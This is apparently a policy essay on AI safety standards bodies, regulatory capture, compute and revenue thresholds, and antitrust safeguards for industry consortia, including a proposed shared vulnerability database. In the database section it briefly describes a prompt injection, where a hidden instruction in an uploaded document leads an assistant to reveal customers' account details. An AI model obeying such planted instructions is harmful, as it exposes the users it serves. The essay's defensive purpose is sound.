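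FINRA's record also suggests that supervision may not be enough. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerage firms "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares labs that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

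### Do safety rules favour the companies that write them?

On September 13 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them, who takes part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". He published this two days before OpenAI confirmed it was working on a standards body, so he can't have been objecting to the details of the Authority. As a competitor, he also has an interest in weaker rules, but his question about who writes them is fair.

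Developers of open models worry about standards they have no technical way to meet. Suppose a standard requires every developer to monitor how people use its model and block anyone who misuses it. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can do this, but a developer that lets people download its model can't, because the model then runs on other people's computers. No open model could meet this standard, even one too weak to be dangerous.

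Yet there might be a good reason for the requirement. If a closed model turns out to help people make a pathogen, its developer can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A fair standard might therefore require more of a dangerous open model before release. It would be better for the standard to set a limit on the danger and let each developer decide how to stay below it. An open model that had never learned the relevant biology could then pass without monitoring.

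Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be among the first companies the Authority evaluates. They would avoid the cost of evaluation at first, but they could come under the Authority's standards later, when their models are more capable, and by then other companies will have written the rules. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this. Even Thomas, who favours an industry body, expects companies that join early to have an advantage in setting norms that are likely to last.

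His own design would subject some companies to rules they had no vote on. Foreign developers would have to comply but could not sit on the board, which would exclude Cohere if it built a frontier model. Companies that deploy open models would answer to the government supervisor and have no part in the industry body. Hassabis, by contrast, would put representatives of the open-source community on the board.

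In November, David Sacks made the broader charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's proposed legislation. But in July he had said that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. That is a strange preference for someone worried about capture, because companies already control the regulator when it is an industry-run body.

Meta and Nvidia are enormous, yet their leaders opposed the federal version. The three labs first sought a body with government oversight, which would have given them less control. Both facts count against the simple story that big companies are using safety rules to crush small ones. But even if the labs sincerely want safer AI, they could still write a standard that suits themselves, since each knows its own methods best. Examining each requirement is more useful than arguing about their motives. For example, testing whether a model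 can guide a novice through making a pathogen reduces a real risk and costs little for a weak model. Requiring every developer to employ 15 safety specialists, however, would burden small companies even if their models couldn't hurt anyone.

Capture could also make the rules too weak. A body run by large labs might be lenient with its members and strict with outsiders, so critics who call the Authority toothless and critics who call it a cartel could both be right. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another such body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions just to respond to public concern.

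### Can thresholds spare small developers?

Supporters of safety rules reply that the rules can be limited to the largest developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Google suggests starting with any company that has trained a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Thomas would use the same figure and writes that only a handful of models on the market exceed it.

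Training a model that just reaches the threshold would cost about $140 million in computing. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 40 percent of its top speed, so the training would take about 70 million chip-hours, at an assumed $2 an hour. A small start-up could hardly afford this. Thomas argues that taking part in a standards body would cost very little compared with computing. That is true of labs that spend billions, but the $20 million in the earlier example would be a seventh of the computing cost of a model that just reached the threshold.

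Newer chips do the same work for less money, so a fixed computing threshold will cover smaller companies over time. Google acknowledges that the amount of computing is also an imprecise guide to danger, and wants to replace it with a test of whether a model can seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a test would be better for safety, but it could apply to a small company that had found an efficient way to build a powerful model, and that company may be the leading labs' most serious new competitor.

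A threshold can also discourage growth. In the earlier example, a developer with revenue just below $500 million makes a profit of $75 million. If the standard applies at $500 million, the developer has to pay another $20 million on reaching it, and its profit won't return to $75 million until its revenue reaches about $633 million. Duties that increase gradually with size would avoid most of this problem.

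Large labs have an interest in where the threshold is set, because it determines who pays and who votes. Thomas would therefore let the government supervisor set it. The Authority has no supervisor and plans to write its own criteria for which models need evaluation.

An exemption also doesn't help a company whose customers want to see a certificate. If a hospital buys only certified models, a start-up below the threshold can't sell to it without a certificate, even though the start-up isn't required to comply. Small developers would need to be able to take the test at a price they could afford.

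Nobody seems to have measured what frontier safety standards cost companies of different sizes. Several smaller developers, including Cohere and Magic, have published safety policies, so they can evidently afford to write one, but regular testing and audits are more expensive. The $20 million in the example is an illustration, but it is plausible for a demanding standard. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 15 of them would account for three quarters of that.

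Privacy law provides some indirect evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines how websites responded when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, they had cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used for European visitors by 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. AI safety standards may work differently, but the study shows that a rule can help large companies because customers feel safer with them, even if small companies can afford to comply.

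### Standards that anyone can adopt

Technical standards for connecting products tend to be easier on small companies. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to use outside tools such as calendars and databases. Connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connections without a common protocol, but only 110 implementations with one, because each application and each tool has to support it only once. Small developers benefit most, because the maker of a popular database might write a connection for ChatGPT but wouldn't write one for an unknown start-up.

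Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up the foundation under the Linux Foundation, and its first members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Bloomberg and Cloudflare, according to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards*. If Anthropic had kept control, competitors could reasonably have feared that it would change the protocol to suit Claude. Large members can still influence later versions because they can assign more engineers to the work. But anyone can use the protocol without passing a test or asking permission, and a company that dislikes a new version can copy the published code and develop it separately.

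A safety standard can't be quite so open, because a dangerous model has to be able to fail it. Some parts can be, such as a common format for reporting incidents or publishing test results. Incident reporting comes closest to this among the tasks planned for the Authority. Approving auditors is much riskier for competition. If the Authority rejects the only auditor a small developer can afford, that developer may lose its customers without having failed a safety test.

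## How can a consortium be designed to keep markets competitive?

Companies have run consortia with their rivals for decades, and about a dozen standard rules have emerged for keeping them within competition law. Each rule prevents a particular harm but also makes the consortium slower, more expensive or less useful.

### Scope and membership

A *written scope* states what members may discuss, so that a meeting about jailbreaks doesn't turn into a conversation about release plans. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement limits sharing to three categories. The Forum also says that vague mandates produce reports nobody can use, while people who need a warning may not get it. However, if the scope is narrow, a new danger may not fit any of the categories.

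The scope should also be public, because publishing it tells an attacker little. The full text of the Forum's agreement isn't public, and a participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, complained that they couldn't tell how, or whether, the Forum would enforce it. The Mercatus Center proposes that antitrust agencies reward a narrow scope by presuming that AI research ventures help competition if they stick to work such as research, testing and validation.

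*Open membership* lets small companies learn about problems as early as their larger rivals. MLCommons' *Get Involved* offers membership or affiliate status to any organisation or individual on non-discriminatory terms. But more members make it harder to keep secrets and reach decisions, so MLCommons also has tiers. Non-profits and government bodies can join as observers without a vote, affiliates can follow open working groups as "silent participants", and organisations on a US trade blacklist can take part only in open projects. MEF (2017), a telecommunications industry group, created a separate membership class for start-ups in its bylaws.

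The Frontier Model Forum is much more selective. In February 2026 it announced plans to pilot sharing with non-members, but intended to start with other frontier AI companies, so small developers would still have to wait.

### Fees and results

*Funding by size* makes wide membership affordable. MLCommons lists yearly dues of $90,000 for companies with at least 500 employees and $18,000 for those with 10 to 499, plus a joining fee of the same amount, though it warned of an increase from June 2025. Academics and individuals pay nothing. But a company with ten employees pays $1,800 per employee in yearly dues, while one with 10,000 pays $9. Dues based on revenue, as SEMATECH's were on chip sales, would be fairer, but members would have to disclose their revenue. An outside accountant could calculate the bills so that rivals don't see each other's figures. Under any such system, large members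 may expect control in return for paying most of the budget.

Rules on *ownership and licensing* stop one member from keeping joint results for itself. The European Commission (2023) expects all parties to have full access to the final results if their joint research is to qualify for the EU's exemption. They may have to pay, but according to Mondaq, a legal news site, the price must not be so high that it effectively blocks access. This protects members but not outsiders. The AI Alliance goes further and requires its projects to make their outputs openly accessible, which helps everyone but gives companies less reason to contribute money. Open access also wouldn't work for a list of unfixed flaws.

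A *publication deadline* limits how long members can keep a head start. SEMATECH limited its members' exclusive use of its chip research to two years, but that is far too long in AI. Ninety days would be more sensible, with extensions for findings that would help attackers. However, a lab may keep its best work out of the consortium if it knows that everyone will soon be able to read it.

### Keeping commercial information out

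US antitrust agencies once had a safe harbour for exchanging information. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, it had these conditions:

- A third party collected the data.
- The data were more than three months old.
- Each statistic came from at least five participants, and none contributed more than 25 percent of it.
- No participant could work out another's figures.

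The safe harbour came from a 1996 policy on health care, but companies in other industries relied on it too. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in 2023, and ITIF, a technology think tank, wants it restored at a minimum.

An *independent operator* keeps raw reports away from rivals. But it costs money, gives hackers a single target and may understand the models less well than the labs do. The Forum's staff would not be fully independent, because they answer to a board of member representatives.

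*Old or aggregated data* reveal less about what a company will do next. European law sets no fixed age at which information becomes historical. According to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), this depends on how often companies in the market negotiate deals and the age of the information they normally use. In AI, a test score is probably out of date after three months, but a plan for a data centre isn't. Old or averaged information makes a poor warning, so a rule of sharing only such data suits statistics better than reports of attacks.

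Companies can also put safety staff in a separate team and forbid them to pass on what they learn. The EU's guidelines suggest using these "clean teams", or outside trustees, to handle commercially sensitive information, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new Horizontal Guidelines*. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) regrets that the guidelines say so little about how such teams should work. Separation is difficult in AI because the person who best understands a jailbreak may also be training the next model. A start-up with eight engineers may not be able to form a separate team at all.

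The EU's guidelines also encourage companies to check the agenda of a sensitive meeting in advance and have lawyers attend, according to another Mondaq article. A lawyer can stop a conversation that might later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. But researchers may speak less freely with a lawyer present, and small companies may struggle to pay for one.

### Observers, rival research and an end date

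Some of the most detailed rules come from the nuclear industry, where the Department of Energy has used the Defense Production Act to set up a consortium of fuel companies with some protection from antitrust suits.

*Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets outside observers attend the consortium's meetings unless the department closes them, for example to protect trade secrets. Observers who gain nothing from a deal between the companies have no reason to keep quiet about it. But their presence also makes companies more guarded, and the department can close so many meetings that observers are rarely admitted. The Department of Energy has published a notice of a series of closed meetings after they had taken place.

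The *right to do rival research* protects competition most directly. SEMATECH's members kept this right, and the European carmakers gave it up when they agreed on tank sizes. Members who have it may duplicate work and save their best ideas for themselves, but a consortium that can't survive this is probably suppressing competition. Members should also be free to leave, as nuclear fuel companies can by giving written notice.

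An *end date* means that someone has to review whether the consortium is still useful. The nuclear agreements expire after five years unless the Energy Department and the Attorney General justify them again. The Attorney General can also end one early, and the companies lose their antitrust protection for anything they do afterwards. A deadline can discourage long projects, but AI changes so quickly that three years would probably be better than five.

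### A shared database of vulnerabilities

Suppose five large labs and thirty small developers hire an independent operator to run a database where they can warn each other about flaws in their models. One of the small developers then discovers that its assistant reveals customers' account details when an uploaded document contains a hidden instruction.

The developer fills in a form with:

- the steps that reproduce the attack
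- the released models it has tried, and how often the attack worked
- a severity rating, for example on the Forum's jailbreak scale
- any sign that attackers are already using the method
- a suggested fix, if it wants to share one

The operator tries the attack on all 35 developers' released models. Twelve companies' models fail, so only those companies receive the working attack.

| When | Who | What they see |
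|---|---|---|
| At once | The operator's security staff | The full report and the sender's name |
| Within 24 hours | Named safety staff at the 12 affected companies | The working attack, without the sender's name |
| Within 3 days | Safety staff at the other companies | A description and any suggested fix |
| After 90 days | The public | A description, unless it would still help attackers |

If attackers are already using the method, the operator sends the warning within an hour and finishes its checks later.

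The database is for flaws in released models. A lab that finds its unreleased model can help design a pathogen should use a different channel. Even an anonymous report would reveal that such a model exists, and rivals could guess whose it is because only a few labs can build one.

Members may never exchange prices, launch dates, computing plans or the names of customers. Few people would put a price list in a vulnerability report, but commercial details can slip in by accident:

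| Forbidden information | How it might slip in | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and costs | "The fix adds 8 percent to the cost of an answer" | Deletes the figure |
| Launch dates | "We need to solve this before our March release" | Deletes the sentence |
| Computing plans | "It appeared in tests on our new cluster" | Deletes the reference to the cluster |
| Customers | "The document came from a hospital we supply" | Writes "an uploaded document" |

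Sharing information about suspected attackers is awkward because they may also be customers. Labs could send hashes of suspicious account details to the operator, which would alert two labs only if their hashes matched. Each lab would then decide for itself whether to close the account, just as members decide independently whether and how to fix a flaw.

Suppose the database costs $6 million a year, twice the Forum's revenue in 2025. If everyone paid the same, each member would owe about $171,000. Instead, the five large labs could pay $1.08 million each and the small developers $20,000 each. A developer with sales of $100 million would then pay 0.02 percent of its revenue, still nearly four times the share that a lab with sales of $20 billion would pay. The large labs would provide 90 percent of the money, so votes can't depend on fees. A board with three members from large labs, three from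 small developers and three independent experts would prevent either group from outvoting everyone else.

The operator words each recipient's copy of an attack slightly differently so that it can trace leaks. If an attack leaks, the operator immediately warns every company whose models are vulnerable and suspends the leaker's access to working attacks while the independent board members investigate. The suspended company still gets warnings about its own models, so that its users don't suffer for its carelessness.

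If the operator fails to filter out a launch date, the company that receives it should object in writing and report it. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that receives sensitive information from a rival and stays silent is generally considered to have accepted it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?*. After the report, the operator deletes the information and keeps a record for the competition authorities.

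Every quarter, the operator publishes the number and types of reports and how long members took to fix the flaws. It waits three months before publishing and applies the old American limits. If each large lab sent 18 percent of the reports and the small developers sent the other 10 percent, the figures would meet those limits. If one lab sent 40 percent, the operator would have to withhold the breakdown or reduce that lab's weight in it. Outsiders would still learn more from these limited figures than from what the Forum has disclosed about its own exchanges.

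Members could also notify the government under the US research act, which would limit any damages to actual losses. MLCommons uses this procedure, according to the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. Just Security argues that the procedure will generally be unavailable for AI collaboration because formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving research. A permanent database with signed rules would suit the procedure better.

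### Trade-offs that rules can't remove

Wide membership makes it harder to keep attacks secret. If each company has a 2 percent chance of leaking a working attack in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with five members and about 51 percent with 35. Sending attacks only to affected companies reduces what each one can leak, but it doesn't make anyone more careful. Excluding small developers wouldn't solve the problem either, because their models would keep the flaws. Wide membership does, however, make it harder to guess which company sent a report.

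To avoid delaying warnings, lawyers can approve the reporting form once and train the operator's staff to check reports, instead of reviewing every report themselves. Suppose members send 1,000 reports a year and the staff miss a commercial secret in 1 percent of them, so that rivals receive ten secrets a year. A lawyer might catch nine of the ten, but if each review took three days, all 1,000 warnings would arrive late. The delays would probably do more harm than the leaks, as long as the secrets are minor and the operator reports its mistakes. The members could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start. According to ProMarket, the department expedited such letters for medical suppliers during the pandemic.

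The operator of an attack database can test a released model much as a customer would, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. This can weaken the operator's independence, because a lab that can withdraw access has some power over what the operator writes. Labs could instead run the database's attacks on their own unreleased models and keep the results private. That would protect their launch plans, but nobody outside the lab would know whether its next model has a serious flaw. A law that guaranteed inspectors access would make it easier to test unreleased models independently, though labs would still have reason to limit what the inspectors could share.

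### Should government convene the talks?

Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wants the government to speed up its planned information-sharing centre for AI companies. He also wants the antitrust agencies to consider a new opinion on sharing information about distillation (Burnham, 2026). Officials can bring rivals together without leaving them to set their own rules, and companies are less likely to discuss prices when a Justice Department antitrust lawyer is present.

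But government talks can also favour large companies. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met at the White House and agreed to a voluntary system for reviewing new models. The administration didn't plan to publish the system. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed it. The system apparently leaves out models that anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". In July, the White House had set up a more inclusive group for sharing information about software flaws. It includes developers of open models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026),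 though the official who announced it didn't name them.

The nuclear fuel consortium shows what close supervision involves. Before its agreement could take effect, the Attorney General had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would do the job. The Justice Department made that finding in April 2026, according to its *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026). An Energy Department official chairs the meetings to draft an agreement, the Justice Department and the FTC attend, and every word is recorded. A federal employee must be present at all later meetings. Companies must keep their messages to each other about the agreement for five years and let officials inspect them. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium*, the department also oversees any direct sharing of data between members.

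The rules require the members to be "reasonably representative" of the industry, but the government chooses them. When asked whether a rejected company could challenge the decision, the Department of Energy (2025) replied that it was reviewing applications carefully and might ask for more information, but it didn't describe an appeal. An AI consortium would need an appeal process, because a small developer could otherwise lose access to warnings without learning why.

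These regulations apply only to nuclear companies, so the government would have to write new ones for AI. The president would also have to find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, which would be easier for cyberattacks than for chatbots that give bad medical advice.

This kind of supervision works better for talks about slowing down than for urgent warnings, because those talks pose the greatest danger to competition and a week's notice does little harm. The nuclear rules, however, let a single company give the department information without the usual formalities, as long as the antitrust agencies promptly get a copy. A government hub could therefore collect warnings quickly, but labs might not send them if they feared a regulatory penalty. An independent operator would probably receive more warnings, and the antitrust agencies could inspect its records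 afterwards.

Officials also need supervision, since they may favour particular companies or keep embarrassing decisions secret. For certain energy-emergency agreements, the U.S. Code lets representatives of congressional committees attend meetings and entitles them to any required transcript within 14 days. The same rule would let Congress check closed talks between AI labs without making the labs' secrets public.

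Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly independent of labs and governments set the pace of AI development. The assembly could decide how much risk people are willing to accept, a question on which engineers and antitrust lawyers have no special authority. But it couldn't grant antitrust protection or force a lab to open its records, so a government would still have to carry out its decision.
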